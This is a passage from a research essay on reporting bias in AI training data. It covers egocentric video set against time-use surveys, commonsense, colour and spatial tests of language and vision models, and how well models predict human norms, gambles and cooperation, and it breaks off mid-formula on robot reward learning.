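The experiment measured validation loss, which is how far the model's predictions were from held-out recordings. No robot attempted the tasks, and a lower loss doesn't guarantee that a robot will complete more of them. The egocentric version also had ten times as many hours of data, though that is fair if such footage is much cheaper to collect. More importantly for HumanNet's design, no version was trained on 1,000 hours of third-person or general web video, so the experiment can't show whether the first-person view helped or whether any video of people would have done as well.

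### Comparing the footage with a time-use survey

Time-use surveys provide a benchmark for how people spend their days. In the American Time Use Survey, interviewers ask a national sample about everything they did during the previous 24 hours. Grauman and colleagues used this survey to decide which activities Ego4D should cover, but they didn't try to match the hours people spend on each.

The table below uses rounded averages from the survey for people aged 15 and over, including weekends and people without jobs. The last column shows how many hours of each activity a 3,670-hour dataset would contain if it matched those averages.

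| Activity | Average per day | Hours in a matching dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | about 9 hours | about 1,400 |
| Paid work | about 3.5 hours | about 540 |
| Television | about 2.7 hours | about 400 |
| Preparing food and cleaning up | about 40 minutes | about 100 |

Ego4D almost certainly contains little or no sleep. This omission is harmless if everyone knows about it, because an analyst can leave sleep out of the comparison, which raises the other figures by 60%.

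The mismatch is more serious for work. Carnegie Mellon University's team recorded over 500 hours in the Pittsburgh area, a large portion of them with skilled workers such as carpenters, landscapers, mechanics and painters. If the footage matched how people spend their time, that team's recordings alone would take up most of the hours for all paid work, although few Americans do these jobs. Office work is probably heavily underrepresented, since screens and colleagues create privacy problems and a person typing is dull to film.

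The recordings include people watching television, but participants performed some of this viewing in Facebook's mock apartments. Watching television is also on the Bristol team's list. Grauman and colleagues say that batteries did not last long enough to film all day, so the videos tend to show the more active parts of a day. That would reduce the share of television, which people mostly watch when they have finished doing other things.

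A hundred hours is probably too low an estimate for cooking in Ego4D. It would be less than 3% of the dataset, which is surprisingly little given that the team collected much of the footage during the COVID-19 pandemic, which led to a great deal of cooking, cleaning and crafts at home.

Americans are only a rough guide to wearers in nine countries, and the survey has errors too, since people forget short activities and may not mention embarrassing ones. These errors are unlikely to explain differences as large as the one for skilled trades. Ego4D is therefore a good indication of the range of things people do, but the survey is a better source for how much time they spend on each.

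EPIC-KITCHENS, which covers only kitchens, comes closer to the survey. Its original volunteers recorded an average of 1.7 hours over three days, or 34 minutes a day, compared with the survey's 40 minutes. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because a visit to the kitchen can also involve eating or making coffee, and most of the volunteers lived outside the United States. Still, the total might have been very different if the volunteers had been showing off for the camera or avoiding it.

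### Does the camera change what people do?

Footage that researchers collect directly is largely free of selection by viewers, because a video does not have to interest anyone to enter the dataset, and it is mostly free of editing for effect. It is therefore much better than uploaded video for learning what ordinary actions look like, including failed attempts and recoveries.

Reactivity may be no smaller with wearable cameras. People seem to get used to small audio recorders, or at least stop mentioning them, but a camera strapped to the forehead is harder to forget, and everyone else in the room can see it. Damen and colleagues had volunteers describe their actions afterwards so that they could cook undisturbed, but the volunteers still wore the camera while cooking. None of these projects tested whether people behaved differently when they wore a camera.

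Such a test would be fairly easy in a kitchen. Researchers could put sensors on the fridge, the kettle and the bin for two weeks and have volunteers wear a camera for only one of those weeks. If the fridge opened less often in the week with the camera, the volunteers were probably snacking less or hiding it. The sensors could detect changes in habits like these, but not changes in manners, such as a kinder tone of voice.

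Task choice would be even easier to correct. EgoMonth's 14 minutes a day would give a useful estimate if a computer picked the minutes at random. One look at a random moment in each of the 1,330 days would show the share of time those 20 people spend cooking to within a percentage point or two. Wearers would still refuse some prompts, and should be free to, but the time of each resulting gap would be known.

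## Tests of what language and image models learn about ordinary facts

Web text mentions murder more often than breathing, but a model that learns from this text might still work out that people breathe more often. To check, researchers ask a model how typical or likely something is, then compare its answers with people's judgments and with how often the text mentions it. The comparison is most informative where people and text disagree, because it shows whether the model has picked up the reporting bias or learned something that writers mostly leave out.

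A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so researchers can test it without a conversation. They can give it the words "Most bananas are" and compare the probabilities of "yellow" and "green". The results depend heavily on the wording. "Killed" is a sensible prediction after "The person is" because newspapers often print such sentences, but that doesn't show that the model would overestimate the number of murders if asked directly.

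### Breathing, dying and turning on a faucet

Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, used published US statistics to estimate how often people do or experience things in a lifetime, from blinking to being murdered. They compared these frequencies with counts from the web text that Gordon and Van Durme had used, and with the predictions of the language models BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They measured the error by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of frequencies match. The divergence was 2.94 for the web text counts, 3.08 for RoBERTa, and 3.77 for both BERT and GPT-2.

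The models' estimates were further from reality than the raw counts from text. They were better for some common actions, such as blinking and eating, but they overestimated dying even more than the text did. BERT's overestimate may come from its training on Wikipedia, which has many entries on dead people. However, two of the four test sentences took the form "The person is", so some of the error may come from their wording.

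The same paper tested whether models predict ordinary outcomes. Given a sentence about a man turning on a faucet, one version of GPT-2 continued with water gushing out of the sink. With a different method of choosing words, it continued with the man's blood spraying everywhere. On two-choice questions about everyday causes and effects, the best model got 61% right, compared with 55% for always giving the most common answer.

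Gordon and Van Durme recommended learning what is normal from sentences about unmet expectations, such as a dropped glass that didn't break. Adding such sentences to the test usually lowered the scores. For example, a model rated it plausible that a cook ran out of onions and yet, for some reason, his eyes didn't water. Onions and watering eyes often appear together in text, and the model seems to have given little weight to the word "not".

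### The color of a banana

Color is easier to test, because people can say what color things usually are. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, asked online workers to rate how often each of 521 objects appears in each of 11 colors. The researchers sorted the objects into 198 with one typical color (such as carrots), 208 with a few (such as apples), and 115 that can be almost any color (such as shirts).

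Writers are less likely to mention an object's color when it is obvious. In Google's collection of digitized books, a color word comes before about 6% of mentions of objects that typically have one color and 20% of mentions of objects that can be any color. The phrase "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana".

Paik and colleagues then tested 14 models that had learned only from text. The models' color rankings correlated at about 0.63 with the word counts but only 0.40 to 0.43 with people's ratings. Paik and colleagues conclude that reporting bias inherently limits models that learn only from text. But the models did almost as badly on shirts as on carrots, so there is only weak evidence that they have particular trouble with obvious colors. CLIP, which learns by matching images to captions, did better. After a little extra training on some of the objects, its correlation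 with people's ratings of the other objects was 0.64, compared with about 0.55 for the best text-only models.

Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models*, extended the tests to shape, material, size and which objects appear together. They also found that images helped, and that larger models did no better than smaller ones. In one of their examples of how text misleads, blue is the color Wikipedia most often mentions with penguins, because one species is called the blue penguin.

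The models in these studies were small by later standards. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, repeated the color test on models with up to 540 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They gave the models five worked examples, then asked for the color of "most" bananas.

| Source of the answer | Parameters | Top color right, all objects | Top color right, one-color objects | Correlation with people | Correlation with word counts |
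|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts in books | none | 36% | 44% | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 44% | 53% | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 58% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 65% | 81% | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| GPT-3 | about 175 billion | 63% | 82% | 0.62 | 0.56 |

As PaLM grew, its answers moved closer to people's judgments and slightly away from the word counts. This is strong evidence against the claim that larger models merely amplify reporting bias. Without the worked examples, the largest PaLM got only 43% right.

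Liu and colleagues point out that their word counts include a color only when it comes directly before the object's name. A longer passage may state the typical color, and a larger model may memorize more such passages. They also counted words in books that aren't the text the models trained on.

### Impossible events and unlikely ones

Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, tested whether models gave the more plausible sentence in a pair the higher probability. In 128 pairs, swapping two nouns mostly made the event impossible, as in "The laptop bought the teacher". In another 129, it only made the event unlikely, as in "The boy tutored the nanny".

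The five language models chose correctly in 93–98% of the first set, where people's ratings were right every time. In the second set the models scored 74–84%, compared with 95% for people and 50% for guessing. Larger models did better on the unlikely events, but even one with 30 billion parameters scored below people. The second set matters more for learning about everyday conduct, since few questions about how people live involve impossible events.

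Language models can fail even to rate impossible events as less likely than possible ones. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, found conditions in which newer models, including Llama 3 and Gemma 2, did worse than chance. These models gave a higher probability to a brake issuing a parking ticket than to an explorer issuing one, seemingly because brakes have more to do with cars.

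Other results are more favorable. *Shades of Zero* (2025) reports that model probabilities broadly align with people's ratings of how likely events are. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) found a direction in models' internal representations that separates probable from improbable events and correlates well with human ratings. These findings are compatible if models contain a good deal of information about likelihood but a sentence's probability only partly reflects it. Kauf and colleagues found that this probability also depends on surface features of the wording.

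### Four things that captions leave out

Images helped with color, so we might expect that training on enough pictures would remove reporting bias altogether. But models learn to connect pictures with language mainly through captions, and captions have reporting bias too. Kamath and colleagues identify four kinds of information that caption writers tend to omit, and explain the omissions with Grice's maxims:

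- **Position.** Writing that a cat is to the left of a dog makes the arrangement sound important.
- **Number.** "A group of cats" takes less effort than counting six of them.
- **Negation.** Nobody mentions that a picture contains no parrots unless someone expected parrots.
- **Time.** If a boy is throwing a ball, it is too obvious to add that the ball will come down afterwards.

The team searched captions by keyword for all four kinds of information in the training data of three families of models, OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP trained on LAION), LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo. The last two can write answers to questions about images. The team also gave the models multiple-choice tests that people find trivial. One test used 412 photographs of two household objects, and the model had to choose among "on", "under", "left of" and "right of". In the others, it had to count the objects in a picture,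 pick which of four attributes an object lacked, or choose whether a picture came before or after an event.

| | Position | Number | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of LAION captions | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Share of LLaVA-1.5's training text | 4.7% | 6.0% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Share of Molmo's training text | 2.2% | 16.8% | 3.2% | 0.3% |
| Score: OpenCLIP (ViT-H/14) | 26% | 60% | 13% | 59% |
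| Score: LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 62% | 49% | 28% | 75% |
| Score: Molmo (7B-D) | 88% | 84% | 41% | 81% |
| Score: OpenAI's o1 | 98% | 88% | 65% | 97% |
| Guessing | 25% | 11% | 25% | 50% |

People scored 100% on every test. OpenCLIP did worse than guessing on negation because it ignores "not". If a photograph shows a red, round, shiny apple, a model that ignores "not" will wrongly choose "not red", "not round" or "not shiny". OpenCLIP's relatively high counting score may overstate its ability, since the pictures in that test came from its training data.

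The ten open-source models were 54 points behind people on average. Six of them were versions of OpenCLIP, which were about 64 points behind, and two were versions of Molmo, which were about 30 points behind, so the average depends heavily on which models the team included.

Only 0.1% of LAION's captions describe a position correctly, but that is still around two million captions, because the dataset has about two billion. By comparison, the word "black" alone appears in 3.2% of all LAION captions.

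### Asking annotators for the missing information

Annotators can describe all four kinds of information when asked. Kamath and colleagues had people caption the same 100 images under different instructions. The instructions used for COCO, an older dataset, produced two captions with a negation and two about time. Instructions that asked for all four kinds of information produced 52 captions with a negation and 44 about time.

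Each set of instructions mostly elicited only what it asked for. The instructions for LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo (the captions written for Molmo) ask for counts and positions, and they produced at most one caption about time. Requiring at least 50 words roughly doubled the mentions of number and position but elicited no negations and nothing about time. COCO's original instructions told annotators not to describe what might have happened before or after the picture, so Grice's maxims aren't the only reason its captions rarely mention time.

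Having a model write the captions doesn't avoid the problem. GPT-4 wrote much of LLaVA-1.5's training text and often got number and position wrong, such as writing "left of" for an object on the right.

There is less evidence that the new instructions produce better models. The team gave LLaVA-1.5 further training on about 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting. Its counting score rose to 54.4%, compared with 50.7% after training on the same number of ordinary examples. The difference is about 19 of the 507 test pictures, and some of it could be chance. The counting examples also came from an existing set of questions, because the team lacked the resources to collect enough captions under the new instructions to train a model.

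Captions collected this way would also not show what is common. If half of the captions in a dataset mention something absent from the picture, a model can learn from them what "not" means, but not how often people would normally mention an absence.

### Why scale helped with colors but not with positions

Kamath and colleagues also tested 32 OpenCLIP models that differed in size and in the amount of training data. Scores on position and time did not improve with scale, while counting improved slowly and negation barely improved. Extrapolation suggests that reaching human performance on counting or negation would take an impractical amount of computation. Adding translated captions from other languages lowered three of the four scores and raised negation from 11.5% to 15.5%. The team concludes that speakers of all languages omit the same information, but results from one model are weak evidence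 for such a broad claim.

Their result seems to contradict the color study, in which scale helped a great deal. One explanation is that writers often mention the color of bananas indirectly. A recipe may say to wait until the bananas turn yellow, and a paint catalogue may list a shade called banana yellow. A large enough model could piece together the typical color from such mentions, and nearly every banana has that color.

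Whether a cat is to the left of a dog depends on the particular picture. If the caption is only "my cat and dog", other text is unlikely to state where they were sitting. A model can learn what "left of" looks like only from pictures whose captions state positions correctly, and collecting more ordinary captions adds few of these. Kamath and colleagues make a related point about time. Black shoes and a black horse are roughly the same color, but the moments before a game and before an exam look very different.

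I find this explanation plausible, but the evidence is incomplete. Nobody has shown that the large language models inferred the colors rather than memorizing sentences that state them. The two studies also covered models of very different sizes. Color knowledge varied little with size among small language models and improved greatly only above about 10 billion parameters, while the largest OpenCLIP models have only around one billion. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their trends might not hold at much larger scale.

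The shares in the table also predict the scores only loosely. Molmo's training text mentions number and negation more often than LLaVA-1.5's, and Molmo scores higher on both. But Molmo also scores higher on position and time, which its training text mentions less often. Molmo also trained on the coordinates of objects in images, which the keyword search didn't count, and this probably helped with position.

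The training method may matter as much as the captions. OpenCLIP learns to pick the right caption for an image from a batch, and recognizing the main objects is usually enough to do that, so it can ignore "left of" even when the caption includes it. *Bi-MCQ* (2026) argues that trouble with negation comes from the way models compare images with text, not merely from scarce data. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that this trouble is worse in smaller models and calls the cause an open question.

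A direct test would train two identical models on the same pictures, one with captions that state positions and the other with captions that omit them. Until someone runs it, the safest conclusion is that one cause of these failures is that captions rarely include the relevant information. The evidence for this is stronger for counting and negation than for position and time.

### Newer models

No one seems to have published a repeat of the color test on models from 2025 or 2026. For images, the simplest failures have largely disappeared. Deng, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report in *Lost in Space?* that most current models score above 90 on basic spatial relations in a single picture, compared with 46.8 for the older BLIP2. Companies rarely disclose their training data, so we can't tell whether scale or deliberately collected captions caused the improvement.

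Harder spatial tests still separate models from people:

| Test | Best model | People | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the camera moved between two photographs (Deng and colleagues) | 66 (GPT-5) | 91 | 50 |
| Varied spatial tasks (*Show, Don't Tell*, 2026) | 61 (GPT-5.4) | 88 | not given |
| Predictive spatial reasoning (*SpaceCast-Bench*, 2026) | 58 | 87 | 26 |

In the last of these tests, models specially trained on spatial tasks scored 26–29, about the same as guessing. Their training may have covered the wrong relations, and the paper suggests this for one type, attachment.

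Reporting bias may contribute to these failures, since people rarely write down how the camera moved between two snapshots, but none of the tests isolates it as a cause. Benchmark builders also look for tasks that models fail, so published benchmarks probably make models look worse than a random sample of spatial questions would.

Language models still have trouble using facts that people leave unsaid. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on tasks with an obvious but unstated requirement. Someone who asks whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash needs to bring the car, but a model may consider only the distance. The models made more mistakes on questions that contained more distracting numbers. When the researchers removed the original framing, the models could often state the missing fact, so at least some of these mistakes come from failing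 to apply it.

Some recent tests look for the opposite error, in which a model relies too much on what is typical. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) found that models miscount when researchers alter pictures of familiar things, for example by giving a game board the wrong number of rows. *CounterCount* (2026) tests whether models count the ears or wheels in a picture correctly when the number is unusual. *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) describes a way to measure the effect for color, by filling in more and more of an object's outline with an unusual color and recording when a model starts to name that color. A model with this problem could do well on a test of typical colors and still call a blue banana yellow.

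## Tests of what language models say people typically do and value

People's behavior varies more than simple facts about objects, such as the color of bananas, and much of what people write is about what others ought to do. A language model could therefore learn those facts well and still be wrong about how people behave. To test this, researchers ask a model to predict what people do or think, or to answer as if it were a study participant, and compare its answers with surveys, experiments or behavioral data.

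Researchers can check a model's answer to "What share of people would take this bet?" against how people actually bet. "Would you take this bet?" tests what the model knows about people only if the researcher has told it to stand in for a person. Otherwise, a model that bets sensibly on its own account isn't making a mistake about people.

### Everyday norms in 90 societies

The Global Study of Everyday Norms provides an unusually broad benchmark. Between July 2023 and May 2024, more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate the behavior was in 150 scenarios. Each scenario puts one of 15 behaviors, such as talking, flirting or reading a newspaper, in one of 10 situations, such as a party. Ratings run from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate).

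In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked four models to estimate the average rating people in each society would give. They began with GPT-5, formed two hypotheses from its answers, and registered them publicly before testing GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both hypotheses held for the later models, which underestimated the differences between societies and were more accurate about behavior that people consider vulgar.

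| Model | Spread between societies (survey = 1) | Correlation with survey across societies | Correlation with survey across scenarios, within a society | Average rating minus survey average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.86 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.83 | −0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.83 | −0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 | −0.44 |

Within a single society, the models ranked the scenarios well. Eriksson and colleagues cite an earlier study of the United States in which models estimated everyday norms more accurately than most human participants did. But the estimated differences between societies were less than half as large as the measured ones. Removing sampling noise from the survey's variation raises the ratio of estimated to measured differences only to between 0.47 and 0.54. Within a society, the models spread their ratings 33–58%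 more widely than the respondents did, so a general avoidance of extreme numbers doesn't explain the small differences between societies. The models also often ranked the societies in the wrong order.

All four models rated the behaviors as less acceptable than people did. We would expect this if text about manners came mostly from people complaining about bad ones. However, the average respondent was 28, and on average 70% of a society's sample were students, who may be more relaxed about manners than others in their society. Eriksson and colleagues point out that the students' averages nearly matched those of the full sample, but this is unsurprising because students made up most of it.

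GPT-5 was best at telling societies apart on kissing (a correlation of 0.62) and flirting (0.58), and worst on talking (0.07) and reading a newspaper (0.11). Eriksson and colleagues suggest that writers discuss cultural differences over vulgar behavior more explicitly. Reporting bias would have this effect, since a travel writer may warn visitors about kissing in public but has little reason to mention newspapers. The explanation is tentative, because the researchers covered only 15 behaviors and didn't count how often text discusses each one.

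The models made smaller errors for more developed societies, but most of this pattern disappeared once the researchers accounted for how unusual each society's norms were and how much its ratings varied between scenarios. When the prompt named no society, three models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States, but those answers weren't especially close to what Americans had actually said.

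The researchers also asked the models to estimate the ratings twenty years earlier, and compared the implied changes with an older survey of 26 of the societies. Three models got the direction of change right for 46–52% of scenarios, and Gemini 3.1 Pro for 65%. Always guessing that people had become more permissive would have been right for 56%.

### Asking in the local language

Respondents had answered the survey in local languages, while the main prompts were in English. Eriksson and colleagues repeated the test for 16 societies and 30 scenarios, using the survey's own translations. The average error fell by 0.02 to 0.11 points, and the correlations across societies rose by 0.04 to 0.12. The translated prompts recovered 22–69% of the missing variation between societies, depending on the model.

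In a further test, the researchers prompted the models about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each country's own language. This almost doubled the differences that Claude Opus 4.6 estimated, from 0.41 to 0.80 of the measured spread, but they followed the survey no more closely. The match improved slightly in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, by amounts no larger than the standard errors.

Algeria and Saudi Arabia used the same Arabic questionnaire, so a model couldn't identify the country from the language alone. No model reproduced the measured differences between the two countries in either English or Arabic. Local text evidently contains some information that English prompts don't elicit, but Eriksson and colleagues can't say how much of the remaining error comes from missing knowledge and how much from the way they asked.

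### Predicting how people gamble

Psychologists have studied choices between gambles for decades, so there are plenty of data on what people choose. The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. A sure $5 and a 50% chance of $10 both have an expected value of $5. A perfectly calculating player always takes the option with the higher expected value, but people often don't.

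In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (2025, first released in 2024), Liu, Geng and colleagues asked models to predict people's choices in 9,831 such problems, each of which at least 15 people had answered. The table shows the results when the models reasoned step by step before answering.

| Model | Correlation of its predictions with the higher expected value | Correlation of its predictions with people's choices |
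|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 |

People's choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with expected value. Every model predicted that people would be more rational than they were, and the more capable models overestimated people's rationality the most.

Part of this comes from what the models were asked. Someone guessing one stranger's choice should always name the more popular option, even if only 60% of people pick it, so a model that never varies its answer isn't necessarily wrong. But the models did much the same when Liu and colleagues asked what share of people would choose each gamble, and the right answer in that example would have been 60%.

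Step-by-step reasoning probably contributed too, because a model that works out the expected values is likely to predict the option with the highest one. Without the reasoning, GPT-4 Turbo's predictions correlated at 0.41 with expected value and 0.60 with people's choices, and in some problems it seemed to ignore the probabilities entirely. GPT-4o could also make less rational predictions when the prompt called for them. When the researchers asked it to predict monkeys' choices, its answers were closer to what people had chosen.

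People also overestimate how rationally others choose. In an older experiment, participants saw which of several sets of objects someone had chosen and inferred what that person liked, reasoning as if the choice had been rational. GPT-4o's inferences from the same 47 observations correlated with theirs at 0.97. If writers explain other people's choices this way, a model could learn the assumption from text. Human judges would also have trouble noticing the error, because an overly rational prediction would seem natural to them.

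These models are now old, and *LLM economicus?* (2024) found exceptions, such as GPT-4 Turbo judging the probabilities of losses less rationally than people do. Newer results mostly concern the models' own gambles. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2 gambled 99% of the time when the gamble had a higher expected value than the sure option, and 3% when it had a lower one. The figures were 84% and 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 83% and 54% for the older GPT-4o-mini. When the expected values were equal, all the newer models took the gamble less than half the time.

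Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave several families of models a large set of experiments designed to reveal human biases. Larger and more advanced models answered questions about preferences more like people, but the most advanced ones often answered questions about beliefs rationally. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) fitted the same choice model to people and to language models. A DeepSeek model and one of OpenAI's chose almost deterministically, which corresponds to a high β in the Boltzmann model, while people and the other models varied more. None of these newer studies shows whether current models still overestimate how rational people are.

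### The first number that comes to mind

A model can estimate an average sensibly and still produce something different when it has to choose one example. In *Exploring Value Biases*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) used separate prompts to ask GPT-4 for the average number of hours of television a person watches in a day, the ideal number, and the first number that came to mind. It answered 3.36, 1.85 and 3.25 respectively. Across 36 such topics, the first number that came to mind fell on the ideal side of the average 24 times. They concluded that models drift from what is typical towards what is desirable.

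The paper's table suggests a simpler explanation, because GPT-4's spontaneous answers were close to 3 for nearly every topic, including 3.7 calories a day, 3.2 hours of sleep a night and 3.35% of students cheating in an exam. For bad things, GPT-4 usually gave an ideal of zero and an average above 3, so an answer of 3 falls on the ideal side of the average. A program that answered "3" to every question would have fallen on the ideal side for 26 of the 36 topics, compared with 24 for GPT-4.

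A second experiment is more convincing because the researchers set the ideal themselves. They invented a hobby called glubbing and gave GPT-4 the hours that 100 people spent on it, which averaged around 45, with a grade for each person's hours. In one version they described glubbing as healthy and gave better grades for more hours, and in another they did the reverse. GPT-4 reported the average accurately each time, but the first number it gave shifted towards the hours with better grades. The prompt stressed the advice heavily, so the experiment shows that models can confuse the ideal with the typical, but it doesn't show how often they do so unprompted.

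The researchers' summary of a larger follow-up, *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), reports the same drift across 500 concepts and 15 models. In a medical example, GPT-4, acting as a doctor, recommended recovery times shorter than its own estimate of the average. The drift was greater in larger models. It was also greater in tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly, than in base models, which have only learned to predict text.

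Tuning also reduces variety, which complicates the finding. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) had tuned models pick at random from equally likely options, and they picked the same one in more than 94% of calls. A model that tends to give the same number would seem to drift towards the ideal whenever the ideal lies in the direction of that number.

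To learn what people do, it is safer to ask a model for an average or a full set of percentages than to have it simulate individuals. A thousand simulated people may all give the same answer, even if the model can describe the range of answers correctly. Direct estimates also contain errors, though these don't necessarily make people look better. For example, GPT-4 estimated 3.36 hours of television a day, more than the American time-use survey's average of about 2.7.

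### Simulated cooperation and simulated personalities

Economists use the public goods game to study cooperation. In one version, four players each receive $20 and decide how much to put into a shared pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. If everyone puts in $10, each ends up with $30. A player who puts in nothing while the others each put in $10 ends up with $35. People typically contribute about half in a single round, but contributions fall towards zero when they play repeatedly.

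Sreedhar, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs*, had several copies of GPT-4o-mini play a public goods game. They varied the game's name, whether players could see one another's contributions, and how much money each player started with. The simulated players responded in the same direction as people in earlier experiments, but often too strongly. A policymaker could learn from them that publicizing contributions raises donations, but might greatly overestimate the increase.

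Misconduct took more setup to produce. Sreedhar and colleagues also simulated a class with hard assignments and strict late penalties, and the students cheated only after the researchers gave them a private room to talk in. Real students also need somewhere private to arrange cheating, so this isn't clearly a flaw, but a researcher who hadn't thought to add the room would have concluded that the policy worked. In another simulation, shoppers abandoned their carts only when the prompt hinted at what was at stake for them.

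*Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models cooperated more than people do and formed a more homogeneous society. In *Humanizing LLMs*, Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) summarize studies using personality questionnaires, in which Gemini and Qwen models scored low on neuroticism and very low on manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy. Some Claude and Mistral models scored higher on manipulativeness, and the results varied with the test and the prompt. These questionnaires mainly describe the character that a model adopts, and its developer may have wanted a polite assistant.

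The descriptions that models write of imaginary people are more relevant evidence. In *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans*, Moon, Kang and colleagues (2026) describe a 2025 study by Li and colleagues, which found that tuned models left hardship, social difficulties and bad experiences out of these descriptions. Moon and colleagues call this the Lake Wobegon effect, after the fictional town where all the children are above average. Social media profiles have similar omissions, but this doesn't prove that the models learned the pattern there, because training a model to be pleasant could have the same effect.

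### Experiments that models predict well

Models can be good at predicting the results of experiments. Sreedhar and colleagues cite a test on an archive of 70 social science experiments, in which a model's predictions correlated at 0.85 with the results of published studies. The correlation was 0.90 for unpublished studies, which couldn't have been in its training data, so the model wasn't just repeating memorized papers.

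Base models can also reproduce some differences between groups. Moon and colleagues gave them long first-person life stories and had them divide money with someone from their own political party or the rival one. In one of the original experiments, Democrats gave $0.66 more to fellow Democrats than to Republicans, and Republicans favored their own side by $0.65. With the life stories, the model Mixtral 8x22B produced gaps of $0.70 and $0.60. With only a list of demographic facts, it produced gaps of $0.26 and $0.22. The model was less accurate in other tests, such as a trust game in which Republicans' real gap was $1.76 and the model's was $1.31.

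These successes are compatible with the failures because an experiment measures the difference between two conditions, so an error that affects both equally cancels out. Overestimating every effect by the same factor, as Sreedhar and colleagues saw in their simulations, also doesn't change the correlation between predicted and actual effects. Cancelling shared errors was not enough in the norms study, because a model needs information about how Algerians and Saudis differ to predict those differences.

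### Selected text, stated norms or later training

A language model could describe people as more rational, proper or alike than they are for several reasons. Its training text may contain an unrepresentative sample of behavior. The text may also state rules more often than it describes conduct, which would mislead a model even if the writers were representative of the population. Finally, developers tune models to give answers that people approve of, and raters may prefer a flattering description of people to an accurate one.

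Comparing base and tuned models that share the same original training text can show the effect of tuning. Moon and colleagues measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing between, on posts from Reddit. Tuned models typically had a perplexity 50–100% higher than base models of the same size, so they had become worse at predicting how people write there. This doesn't show that they had also become worse at predicting what people do, because training a model to write tidy paragraphs should raise its perplexity on Reddit whatever its estimate of how often people argue.

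Moon and colleagues rely on earlier studies for the claim that base models simulate people better. Their own main experiments compare ways of prompting base models. Their claim that base models capture the voices of billions of users is too generous, because a base model learns only from people whose writing reached the dataset, and a small minority of users writes much of what appears online.

Other evidence points to tuning as one cause. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* traces the repeated answers to tuning, and *A Theory of LLM Sampling* reports that tuning strengthens the drift towards the ideal. The text may also contribute, because tuning may have strengthened a drift that was already there. But that summary lists the origin of the ideals as an open question and says that the researchers have separated the possible causes "only coarsely".

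Selected text is a more speculative explanation. Liu and colleagues suggest that models portray people as too rational because editors remove mistakes and poor reasoning from books, articles and blog posts. They didn't test this, and tuning or step-by-step reasoning could explain their results instead. The text is a more plausible explanation for models' greater accuracy on norms about kissing and flirting than on norms about newspapers, since developers have no obvious reason to use tuning to teach the first country by country and neglect the second. That still doesn't show whether the missing information was never written down, was lost in filtering, or is in the model but hard to elicit.

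*Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (2024) found that the internal representations of a language model trained on arithmetic could predict how people choose between gambles, and between sooner and later rewards. Some resemblance to human choices can therefore come from how a model represents numbers, without any text about how people behave. The experiment doesn't compare a selected record of behavior with a more complete one.

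None of the studies described here isolates the effect of selection. To test it directly, researchers could train otherwise identical models on text collections that differ only in how their builders selected the text, for example by popularity or at random. They would ask the base models about topics that surveys have measured, tune all the models in the same way and ask again. Differences between the base models would measure the effect of selection, and the change in each model after tuning would measure the effect of later training. Separating the effect of stated norms from the effect of selecting which behavior to include would require another collection, with the same mix of behavior but without the sentences that say what people ought to do.

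## Robots and video models trained on footage of people

Robots that learn from footage of people offer a somewhat clearer case than language models, because anyone can see whether the microwave door opened.

Footage of a person opening a microwave doesn't include the motor commands a robot would need. Researchers therefore often use the footage to learn a reward. The robot then practices the task and favors the movements that receive the most reward.

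### Counting frames to the end

Many of these methods assume that later frames in a video are closer to the goal. Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *VIP*, applied this idea to Ego4D, the large collection of wearable-camera footage. In their method, every frame before the last costs one point, so frame t of a video with T frames has the value

V(t) = −(T − t)

if we ignore a discount on distant frames. A frame 200 frames before the end is worth −200, and the last frame is worth 0. The program learns to convert each picture o into a list of numbers, φ(o), so that the distance between two lists reflects the time between the pictures. Suppose g is a picture of the finished task and the robot changes the scene from o₁ to o₂. Its reward is

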